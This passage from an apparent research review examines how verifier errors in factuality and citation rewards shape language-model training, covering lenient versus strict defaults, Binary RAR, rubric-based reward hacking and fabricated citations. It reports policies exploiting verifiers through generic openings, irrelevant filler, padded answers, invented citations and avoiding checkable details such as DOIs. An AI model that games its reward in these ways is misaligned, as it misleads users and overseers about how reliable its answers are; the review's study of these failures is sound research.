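Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the disagreement by asking whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. Random errors mainly slow training, but can also lower the final score when training time is limited or a KL penalty restricts the policy. False positives that a policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In one study they review, a language-model judge gave credit for generic openings, and 94% of the trained policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

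Some false positives are systematic yet hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which incomplete code tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The rewarded errors did not grow over 800 steps. Each weak test accepted particular wrong programs for a particular task, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

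Factual verifiers both over-credit and under-credit claims. A search that happens to miss a page produces something close to a random false negative, and a strict default passes that error on to the policy. A lenient default avoids this error, but it also credits claims about private remarks every time, and a policy can learn to rely on that. The evidence favours strictness mainly for private remarks and similar claims, but it comes largely from other tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

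### Shortcuts that work on every prompt

Unlike Zhang's scattered test failures, a general trick works on many prompts, and training might amplify it more for that reason. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. In some runs every problem had a different wrong answer, and in others several or all problems shared one. The verifier's error rate was the same throughout.

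Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16%, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so it is unclear whether it increased at this learning rate. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points when the problems had the same accepted wrong answer and fell by about 10 points when they had separate ones. GRPO with groups of eight answers showed a similar difference.

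The effect arises because all the problems share the same parameters. Training on a problem where a wrong answer passes pushes that answer's probability up, and training on a problem where it fails pushes the probability down, in proportion to how often the model gives that answer there. If a wrong answer passes on only one problem, training on the others therefore pushes its probability down. As a rough rule, training favours the wrong answer overall when the share of problems on which it passes is larger than the model's overall pass rate, with more weight on problems where the model gives that answer often. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered.

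By inference, a lenient default resembles the common wrong answer. It accepts an unrecorded remark about almost anyone, so few prompts would discourage the policy from making such remarks. A wrong date that is accepted because one page is missing is more like a wrong answer that passes on a single problem, since the policy's guessed dates would still be contradicted on other prompts. A strict default would discourage unrecorded remarks on nearly every prompt, including those where they happen to be true.

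The analogy is imperfect because the common wrong answer in the multiplication task was the same two digits every time, whereas invented remarks about an engineer and a chemist share only a pattern. Li, Pandey and Chen argue that errors reinforce one another when the model produces them by the same internal process, even if the wording differs. A stock sentence about what someone privately told a relative might meet that condition, but they have not measured the effect in a full-sized language model. Their model had only 101,706 parameters and learned the wrong answers from examples before reinforcement learning began.

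They also compared two repairs to the verifier that removed the same number of errors. Removing the common wrong answer left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate at the higher learning rate. If this carries over to factual training, changing how a verifier treats unrecorded remarks would matter more than fixing the same number of unrelated search failures.

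## Factuality training with lenient and strict rewards

Results with Binary RAR suggest that a lenient default does not always draw a policy towards uncheckable claims. The reward penalises only contradictions, yet when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained models with it, the models wrote far fewer claims in biographies, and evidence supported a larger share of them.

### Shorter biographies under a lenient reward

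They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real users' requests for factual answers. The tests included biographies and WildHallucinations, a benchmark that emphasises little-known people, places and things. The test rule was stricter than the training rule. It counted a claim as a hallucination unless retrieved passages supported it, so an uncheckable claim that was not penalised in training counted as an error in the test.

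The table gives results for the larger model. Its last column is the AlpacaEval score, a measure of general quality.

| Reward used in training | Hallucinated claims in biographies | Hallucinated claims in WildHallucinations | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 |
| VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 |
| A language model's rating of overall quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 |

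The smaller model's rate on biographies fell from 81.9% to 46.5% with Binary RAR. So even under a strict test, the lenient reward did at least as well as VeriScore, which requires support. This doesn't show that leniency helped, because Binary RAR also judges the whole answer at once, and the VeriScore run stopped after 1,000 steps, about half the usual length.

The number of uncheckable claims per biography almost certainly fell. The average biography had 21.2 unsupported claims before training (30.0 minus 8.8 correct ones) and 5.0 afterwards (13.6 minus 8.6). Uncheckable claims could have increased only if fewer than 5.0 of the original 21.2 were uncheckable, so the evidence would have had to contradict more than three quarters of the unsupported claims. Contradictions made up only 6% of the unsupported claims that VeriScore's annotators labelled, and at most two thirds of the FActScore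 sample from Perplexity AI.

The change in uncheckable claims' share of the biography is much less certain, because the published figures are consistent with either a rise or a fall. If contradictions made up two thirds of the unsupported claims before training, about 7 of the 30 claims were uncheckable, or 24%. The reward targets contradictions, so all 5.0 unsupported claims that remained after training could have been uncheckable, which would put the share at 37%. At the 6% rate, the share would instead have started at about 66% and fallen.

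On short questions, the model learned to decline. On PopQA, which asks about subjects of varying popularity, its rate of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, which it had rarely done before training. When the instructions required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so training hadn't impaired its recall of the facts.

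### Why the model cut claims instead of adding safe ones

Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute Binary RAR's results to the combination of judging the whole answer and giving it a single pass or fail. They compared it with rewards that lacked one or both of these features.

| Reward | Unit checked | Value | Claim without evidence | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Each claim | A share | Counts against the answer | Irrelevant facts and high-level truisms |
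| Conflict-only VeriScore | Each claim | A share | Counts in its favour | Correct but less relevant statements |
| Binary VeriScore | Each claim | Pass if the share reaches a threshold of 0.5 | Counts against the answer | Sensitivity to style, lower quality |
| Rating-based RAR | Whole answer | 0 to 10 | Can lower the rating to about 5 if the evidence is unclear | Writing in styles the verifier favours |
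| Binary RAR | Whole answer | Pass or fail | No effect | Shorter answers of similar quality |

The first two rewards differ mainly in the verifier's default, so they come closest to a controlled test of leniency. Both policies learned to make safe statements that did little to answer the question. Chen, Asai and colleagues report no shift towards invented claims under the lenient reward, but they did not count uncheckable claims under either reward.

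Binary RAR's whole-answer scoring is a good explanation for why the policy doesn't add filler. If the evidence contradicts one of an answer's ten claims, adding ten safe statements raises a conflict-only score from 0.90 to 0.95 but leaves Binary RAR at zero. Whole-answer scoring explains less well why the policy doesn't invent uncheckable claims, because a passing answer gets a reward of 1 with or without them.

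The whole-answer check also used fairly little evidence. The verifier received eight passages of 512 tokens for the entire answer, whereas the VeriScore baseline retrieved four passages of 256 tokens for every claim. A policy could in principle have exploited this by writing so much that the eight passages covered little of it, but the biographies got shorter.

The KL penalty doesn't explain the lack of padding either, since weakening it made answers very brief. Whether the penalty keeps answers informative is less clear, because the main 8-billion-parameter run used the same weak coefficient as that ablation, 0.001, and lost less than a point on AlpacaEval. The ablation may have used the smaller model, or early stopping may have ended the main run before its answers became too short.

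Early stopping would probably halt a policy that gives very short answers sooner than one that invents details. AlpacaEval's judge compares answers without retrieved evidence, so it is more likely to penalise a one-line biography than a fluent one with invented details. Early stopping is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of padding, but a rare tactic may need more than 2,000 steps to become common.

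A third possibility is that Binary RAR gives no extra reward for detail, so the policy had no reason to replace the claims it cut. This fits the calculation that silence and uncheckable claims earn the same reward. It also fits the quality-rating run, in which the reward favoured elaboration and hallucinations in biographies rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. But no run tested the explanation directly by combining Binary RAR with a detail bonus.

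Removing prompts with fewer than three documents may matter as much. An invented detail is more likely to contradict a retrieved page when the subject is well documented, so training on the remaining prompts may have discouraged the policy from inventing details. This protection was partial because the researchers found the pages by searching with a reference answer rather than with the policy's own claims. No ablation restored the discarded prompts, and the people in the biography test all come from Wikipedia, so the reward remains untested on people with almost no public record.

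### A second attempt with both rewards

*Only Say What You Know* retrained Binary RAR as a baseline. On Qwen3-8B, factual precision in biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the original experiment had raised it from 23.8% to 54.2%. The two papers used different verifiers to measure precision, and differences in training data or training length could also contribute to the gap.

The retraining is useful mainly because it tested a strict reward, a version of the Meta team's reward, alongside the lenient one. The table shows average precision over five benchmarks, with missing evidence counted against the model.

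| Starting model | Before training | Strict reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The results for the two rewards never differ by more than 2.4 points, and neither reward is consistently ahead. If leniency had made the policy drift strongly towards uncheckable claims, Binary RAR should have had clearly lower precision, because the test counts those claims as unsupported.

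The lenient default is an unlikely cause of Llama-3.1-8B's drop in precision on Factory, a set of difficult factual prompts. With Binary RAR, precision fell from 58.9% to 50.8%, while the model's score for the number of supported claims rose from 59.8 to 82.9. The model was evidently writing more supported claims, but its unsupported claims grew faster. The strict reward produced almost the same change, with precision at 50.1% and the other score at 84.4. A more likely cause is the preliminary training that taught the Llama models to reason before answering.

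The paper's own method improved precision much more. It uses supervised training to teach the model to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, then base its answer on the reliable steps. A step counts as reliable if searches support a large enough share of its claims. This raised Qwen3-8B's average precision to 70.8% but lowered its score for the number of supported claims from 79.4 to 73.1.

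### Rewards that require support

Strict rewards also caused problems. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the detail and relevance terms to the Meta reward to discourage short and off-topic answers. The next table shows each term's effect, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward terms | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
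|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |

With a reward for precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in this comparison, so the answers did not become less detailed. The drop in detail came one stage earlier, before reinforcement learning, when the team trained the model on its most precise sample answers, which lowered the number of supported claims to 17.5.

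Irrelevance was harder to fix. Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

The relevance term reduced this filler, but it also raised the share of added claims that lacked support. Without the term, the detail bonus brought 8.3 more supported claims and 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 5% of the additional claims lacked support. With the term, the bonus brought 3.8 more supported claims and 2.0 more unsupported ones, so the share was 34%. Further detail about the subject is harder to know and verify than general truths. The differences are small and compare averages from single runs, so they only suggest a mechanism. If it holds, combining a relevance term with a lenient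 default could encourage uncheckable claims, because the relevance term removes the safer option of adding general truths.

Amatya and colleagues compared this method with four others, all trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none was significantly better overall than the untrained model. In biographies, evidence supported 34.2% of claims after training with the Meta reward, compared with 35.1% before. FAITH, a method designed for short questions, had the highest precision, 37.4%, but wrote an average of 0.6 claims per biography. After they removed irrelevant claims, the Meta method did have a small but significant advantage on a score combining precision with the number of supported claims, 0.342 against 0.325.

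Their examples show how strict rewards can favour filler. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it wasn't sure it had any information, then described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 from the precision term and nothing for relevance. The run that produced it had omitted the relevance term by mistake, but a second run with the term restored scored about the same on the benchmarks. Under a contradiction-only reward, an invented biography of Suarez would have scored as well as this answer, as long as no retrieved page contradicted it.

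It is less clear that the reward caused the filler. With the Meta method, 36% of biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that gave long answers. The reward did favour such claims, but the policy may not have had time to respond. The run lasted 400 steps, 11% of the published training, and updated only a small set of added parameters. Its average reward rose by just 0.014.

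The amount of filler is also uncertain. For the methods that gave long answers, using an automatic filter to remove irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general factual requests. These drops are upper bounds, because when Amatya and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that 99% of the claims the filter kept were relevant but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

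### Rewards for covering a list of points

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with a different kind of reward, one that gives points for content and takes away little for errors. Each question has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the verifier considers satisfied. A claim that no criterion covers does not affect the score, much like an uncheckable claim under Binary RAR.

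In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria for what an answer should include. Only 8.6% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content, perhaps because it is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training without seeing the rubrics. On medical questions, with the stronger of two training verifiers, their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

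| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the trained model showed smaller changes in the same direction.

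This is the opposite of what happened with Binary RAR, and it fits the idea that rewarding detail explains the difference. But the evidence is correlational, and the two experiments also differ in model, subject matter and verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the weights of the criteria to test the explanation.

Their claim counts suggest that the trained model made more mistakes because it wrote more. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the correlation with the error rate per claim was almost exactly zero. These figures show no sign of a shift towards less reliable kinds of claim, but they might not reflect such a shift if the check accepted plausible statements that no source confirms. The judges who rated factual correctness might also have accepted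 such statements, because they received the question and the two answers but no retrieved evidence.

Results were worse with a weak verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three leading models all disagreed when the training verifier judged a criterion newly satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In about a third of the errors, the verifier gave credit for content the answer had only implied or had left out.

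### The share that nobody tracked

None of these studies reports how the share of uncheckable claims changed during training, and no other published study seems to have tracked it. The Meta team and *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore's two categories, which group uncheckable claims with contradicted ones. Amatya and colleagues did the same in their main results. Their human annotators could answer "cannot tell from evidence", but the published comparison counts that answer as unsupported and covers only 300 claims from finished models. Mahmoud and colleagues counted incorrect claims without a separate category for missing evidence.

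This should be fairly easy to measure. Chen, Asai and colleagues' evaluation prompt already lets the judge mark each claim as supported, contradicted or inconclusive, so they could report the three counts separately for each saved version of the model. The test would need to cover people with little public record as well as people with Wikipedia pages. It would also need a broader search than the one used in training, because some claims marked inconclusive will be true but missed by the first search.

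## Citing sources that the verifier cannot open

A citation makes a claim easier to check only if the verifier can open the source. Otherwise the claim is still uncheckable and only looks better documented. Suppose the policy cites an article in a subscriber-only lighthouse history journal as the source for Edda Marlow's remark to her brother. The article might contain the remark, contradict it or never mention Marlow, and the verifier can't find out which.

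### Four tests of a citation

A full citation check establishes whether the source exists, whether the verifier can open it, whether it deals with the right subject, and whether it supports the claim. A program can confirm that an article exists, even a paywalled one, by matching its title, authors and year to a record in a catalogue such as Crossref or OpenAlex. The title or abstract is often enough to judge relevance, but checking support usually requires the full text.

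| Cited source | Exists | Opens | Relevant | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paywalled article | Catalogue record confirms it | No | Abstract may show it | Usually unknown |
| Dead web link | Unknown, unless the citation also gives a title | No | Title may suggest it | Unknown |
| Letter in an offline archive | Unknown, unless the archive has an online catalogue | No | Unknown | Unknown |
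| Invented article | No record | No | Unknown | Unknown |

A paywall therefore defeats the check at the second step and a letter in an uncatalogued archive defeats it at the first.

### How much of the literature is closed

In *Ref Verifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) measured how often a program can find a reference's full text. Their tool, which helps peer reviewers check whether cited papers support a manuscript's claims, found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references from 23 papers. Of the 421 it missed, just over half (231) were paywalled with no free copy anywhere on the web, 113 had a free copy that the tool overlooked, and 77 lacked the identifiers needed to look them up. Better software could have found many of the references in the last two groups.

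The tool found 86% of the references in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. It found 90% of papers from 2020–2022 but only 45% of those from before 2015. If the tool were used to compute a training reward, the default for missing evidence would apply to about 65% of biomedical references but only 14% of those in computer science.

Estimates of how much research is free to read depend on the database and years covered. *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) puts the open share at 32% of papers published in 2011 and 55% of those from 2021. The 2021 figure was 43% in engineering and technology, 51% in the humanities and 58% in the social sciences. Céspedes, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Funders' open access mandates*, examined 28.8 million papers and found a lower share. Until 2020, about three quarters of articles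 were not openly available, and then the open share began to rise steeply. Narrower fields vary even more. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, cite older studies in which the open share was above 80% in astronomy and below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering.

A program may be unable to open even a free article. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. An earlier review had identified 102 of them. Without a library login, Codex found 42 and Claude Code found 15. With a university login, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79.

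Barriers other than subscriptions also kept the agents from finding articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, so the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before login. Codex was not blocked and found eight, so one verifier can sometimes open a source that another cannot. Another publisher offers the text of some older articles only as scanned images, which a text search cannot match. The agents had to discover the articles, so these figures may overstate how hard it is to open a source when the citation is already known.

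A verifier might also check a closed source indirectly. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) points out that researchers read subscription articles and restate the findings in open-access papers, which machines can read. But a restatement is only as reliable as its author. Mocan and colleagues mention a claim about muscle damage that gained authority as it spread through a network of 242 papers, even though no data supported it.

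### Working links and unsupported claims

AI research agents mostly cite web pages that open. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models with web search and scored their citations separately for working links, relevance and factual support. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
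| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 14 models tested, unsupported claims were a much bigger problem than inaccessible pages. Twelve scored above 94% on working links, and only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 link checks failed, but factual support ranged from 24% to 77%. When Onweller and colleagues allowed longer searches by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked.

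The support scores may be somewhat too low because the program assumes that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not be meant to cover. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the test.

Agents cite closed sources more often when a task calls for scientific papers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven research agents looked for papers from before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. Five of them invented no citations. Of the real papers cited by all seven agents, 37% were closed or paywalled, and a rule that gave no credit for sources the verifier couldn't open would have penalised the agents for citing them.

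Models that cite from memory invent far more citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models without search and looked for each one in three scholarly databases. Between 11% and 57% of each model's citations had no good match. Among the confirmed citations, 77% to 92% were open access, well above a baseline of 50–55%, perhaps because open papers appear more often in the models' training text. The open-access figures leave out invented citations, which are neither open nor closed, and the study covers finished models rather than changes during training.

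### What happens when a prompt asks for sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after *post-training*, the supervised and reinforcement learning that turns a base model into an assistant. Its 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation because the work did not exist.

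Naboulsi put every question to twelve *checkpoints*, or saved versions of a model. They came from three model families, each saved as a base model and after three successive stages of post-training. Naboulsi used four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that said uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation under the first two prompts.

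| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 points relative to base models. Longer answers don't fully explain the increase, because asking post-trained models for citations produced about 28 points more fabrication than asking them for a long answer.

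The fall among base models is less informative, because they often ignored the request and cited nothing. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, the fabrication rate instead rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi added this model later, along with two other checkpoints. Across all 15 checkpoints, the gap between post-trained and base models was 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models was almost the same as before the additions.

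Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would favour the post-trained models. A simple preference model received only surface features of each answer: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author and journal names looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. When it compared answers from base and post-trained models in a family it had not trained on, it preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time.

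This preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. The post-trained model averaged 1.31 citations per answer and the base model 0.09. When Naboulsi compared only pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and nearly all the pairs were ties. A reward that counts citations without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more, much as a detail bonus favours answers with more claims. The test does not show that any developer used such a reward.

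The study also doesn't show that a reward caused the fabrication, because Naboulsi never varied the reward during training. Post-trained models follow instructions more readily, so they may invent citations because a prompt asks for citations they can't supply. The timing is also evidence against reward as the main cause, since most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no verifier scores its output. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base level after that stage and 17 times after the next, which trains on preferences between answers, and the final stage added no measurable increase.

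Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most on real but obscure works, where the incentive to invent should be strongest. This pattern did not appear in either the original analysis or the larger one.

### What the "unverifiable" verdict contained

Naboulsi first checked 40,840 citations against five scholarly and legal databases, and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. A language-model judge with web search then examined the fabricated and unverifiable groups. When a hand check suggested that many "real" verdicts were also wrong, the judge examined 6,852 of the citations that a database had matched. The table covers only these 6,852.

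| Field | Citations | Unverifiable | Unverifiable with access refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific literature | 3,493 | 75 (2.15%) | 12 |
| Medicine | 2,786 | 101 (3.63%) | 27 |
| Case law | 573 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 6,852 | 188 (2.74%) | 45 |

In 45 of the 188 unverifiable cases (23.9%), the judge's written reasoning recorded blocked access, such as an error from a publisher's website or a page that would not load. The true share is probably higher, because the judge may not have recorded every block. The higher rate in medicine fits Mocan and colleagues' results, where biomedical papers were the hardest to obtain.

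The overall rate of 2.74% is a poor guide to citations in general, because a database match makes a citation easier to find. Among the 31,980 citations that the first pass did not confirm, the judge left about 14% undecided.

Many of those verdicts changed when Naboulsi reran the judge with the same prompt. In one batch, the judge had marked 33 citations unverifiable, but on the second run it labeled 14 of them real and 14 fabricated, and left five undecided. In an earlier batch, 29 verdicts changed from unverifiable to fabricated and only two changed to real. "Unverifiable" therefore covered both genuine and invented works, in proportions that varied by batch.

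Naboulsi's rules also kept the first pass's verdict by default when the judge couldn't decide, so the 188 citations in the table still counted as real. The main analysis excluded answers whose only citations remained unverifiable. Treating those citations as fabricated instead changed the result only from 47.8 points to 48.4, because it affected fewer than 1% of answers.

In case law, the judge may have accepted fabricated citations. It could not use CourtListener, the database of US court decisions that the first pass had searched. Yet among the citations that the first pass had not confirmed, it called 57% of the legal ones real, compared with 34% in the scientific literature and 27% in medicine. It settled nearly half of the legal citations after one search and called 90% of those real. Naboulsi warns that one search may confirm that a case with the right name exists without confirming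 that the cited volume and page belong to it. The 12 unverifiable legal citations are too few to give a meaningful rate.

### A reward for citations that exist

The study closest to a direct test of citation rewards is a Stanford student report. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama models to cite real works from memory. The verifier searched Crossref and OpenAlex for each reference and never opened the cited work. The reward was

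R = (valid − 2 × invalid) ÷ N − 0.1 × (uncited sentences ÷ all sentences)

where N is the number of references. An answer without references received −1. An answer with six valid and two invalid references, and a citation in every sentence, would therefore score (6 − 4) ÷ 8, or 0.25. A paywalled article counts the same as an open one, and neither has to support the sentence that cites it.

Goyal trained the 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions. At the best checkpoint, the share of invalid references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of references per answer barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.7, but the number of valid references rose by 71%. Further training brought no improvement.

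The share of the model's references that included a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, also fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal attributes this to the risk that an invented DOI leads to a different paper and exposes the reference as false. This is perhaps the closest example in the citation experiments of a policy avoiding checkable detail, although the verifier could still search for the title and authors.

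The policy also cited famous sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the test answers. On some questions this produced better references, including landmark cancer trials. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a paper on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known research on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. A famous paper is a safe choice under this reward because the model is more likely to remember its title correctly and isn't penalized if the paper is irrelevant.

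Citing nothing was also a safer option under this reward, since an answer with no references would have scored higher than the average answer both before training (−1.56) and at the best checkpoint (−1.31). Yet the model kept citing about as many works as before, probably because answers without references were rare among its samples.

Goyal calls the reward signal unspoofable because a reference either matches a catalogue record or doesn't. In a separate test with 47 references, the verifier accepted no false ones. Naboulsi's first-pass database check had also done well in an earlier study, but in the later one the judge ruled that 26.8% of the 6,852 re-examined matches were fabricated. Some had real identifiers or titles attached to the wrong work. Goyal used different matching rules, so that verifier's error rate may be much lower, but a policy trained against a matcher could learn to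 produce whatever false matches it accepts.

### Whether training favours closed sources

No published study appears to show a policy shifting towards citing closed sources during training. Naser measured open access only for works cited by finished models. Naboulsi compared training stages but did not report how many cited works were paywalled at each stage, and Goyal did not record access. The available evidence suggests that models tend to cite open and famous works.

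A reward could still encourage a policy to cite closed sources if it checks support on pages that open and ignores citations to pages that don't. For several of the agents that Onweller and colleagues tested, open sources supported only about half of the claims citing them. A policy like that could raise its score by citing paywalled articles for its doubtful claims instead. Counting citations that can't be opened as unsupported removes that incentive, but it also discourages honest citations to closed work.

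Some rewards for research agents avoid the problem by limiting what a policy can cite. *DR Tulu* (2025) keeps a store of text snippets, each with an identifier. One part of its reward is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet in the store, so an invented identifier lowers the score. For another part, a judge compares each claim with the cited snippets and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model to find the paper that a passage should cite, and the model can choose only from papers it has already retrieved. Under either system, a policy cannot earn credit by citing a source that the verifier cannot open, but it also cannot cite a useful source that its search missed.

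These restrictions still leave some leniency. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar citation reward, and its judge can rate a statement "fully supported" if the snippet supports most of its information. A policy could therefore add a small uncheckable detail to a well-supported statement without losing credit. In *DR Tulu*, a claim with no citation scores 1 on the support measure if the judge decides that it doesn't need one, and 0 otherwise. A remark about the colour of Marlow's lantern room would score 1 if the judge thought it too minor to need a source.

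## Obscure courts, private figures and other claims with no public record

A claim can look well documented without any citation. An exact date or a percentage to one decimal place suggests that someone looked the fact up, but the only record that could confirm it may be in a court's storeroom, a company's database or a clinic's files.

### Three claims and the records that would settle them

Suppose a policy makes three claims, all invented for this example. In a legal answer, it writes that on 12 March 2009 Judge Ines Corrow of the Vale Harbour County Court ruled that a landlord owed a lodger 28 days' notice. In a market summary, it writes that orders from independent ship chandlers fell 11.4% in the third quarter of 2019, according to a dataset sold only to subscribers. In a medical answer, it writes that 31 of 38 patients at the Brackwater hand clinic returned to work within six weeks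 of getting a new splint.

| Claim | Record that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The unreported ruling | The signed order and the case file | The court's registry, and perhaps the parties' lawyers |
| The fall in orders | The data for that quarter and the method of calculation | The vendor and its subscribers |
| The clinic's results | Follow-up notes for every patient who received the splint | The clinic, which must keep the notes confidential |

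Precise details persuade partly because people usually need a source for them, and anyone who has seen the file could expose an invented ruling. A language model can write "31 of 38" as easily as "most patients", so the exact figure doesn't show that anyone consulted a record. If the model has only a general idea that such splints help, "most patients" has a fair chance of being right, but an exact count will almost certainly be wrong.

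A verifier without access to the record cannot contradict the exact count, but it may be able to confirm surrounding details, such as the court and the judge. If both exist, the extractor can split the legal answer into two supported claims, that the court exists and that the judge exists, and one uncheckable claim about the ruling. The supported claims raise the score without making the ruling any more likely to be real.

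### Errors about less prominent law

Much of the evidence on obscurity comes from American case law. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked four models for facts such as a case's citation, who wrote the opinion and whether the court affirmed the earlier decision. On questions with a known answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth.

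Some of the difference between courts may come from the questions. A question about which court decided a case has one possible answer at the Supreme Court level, 13 at the appeals level and 94 at the district level. Prominence doesn't fully explain the difference, because the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which has a reputation as the most influential appeals court. Every case in the sample came from the published volumes of federal opinions, so even the most obscure was better documented than an unreported county court ruling.

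Those models are long out of date, but the problem has persisted. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes only errors that someone noticed, so it probably misses many invented rulings from courts whose files are hard to search.

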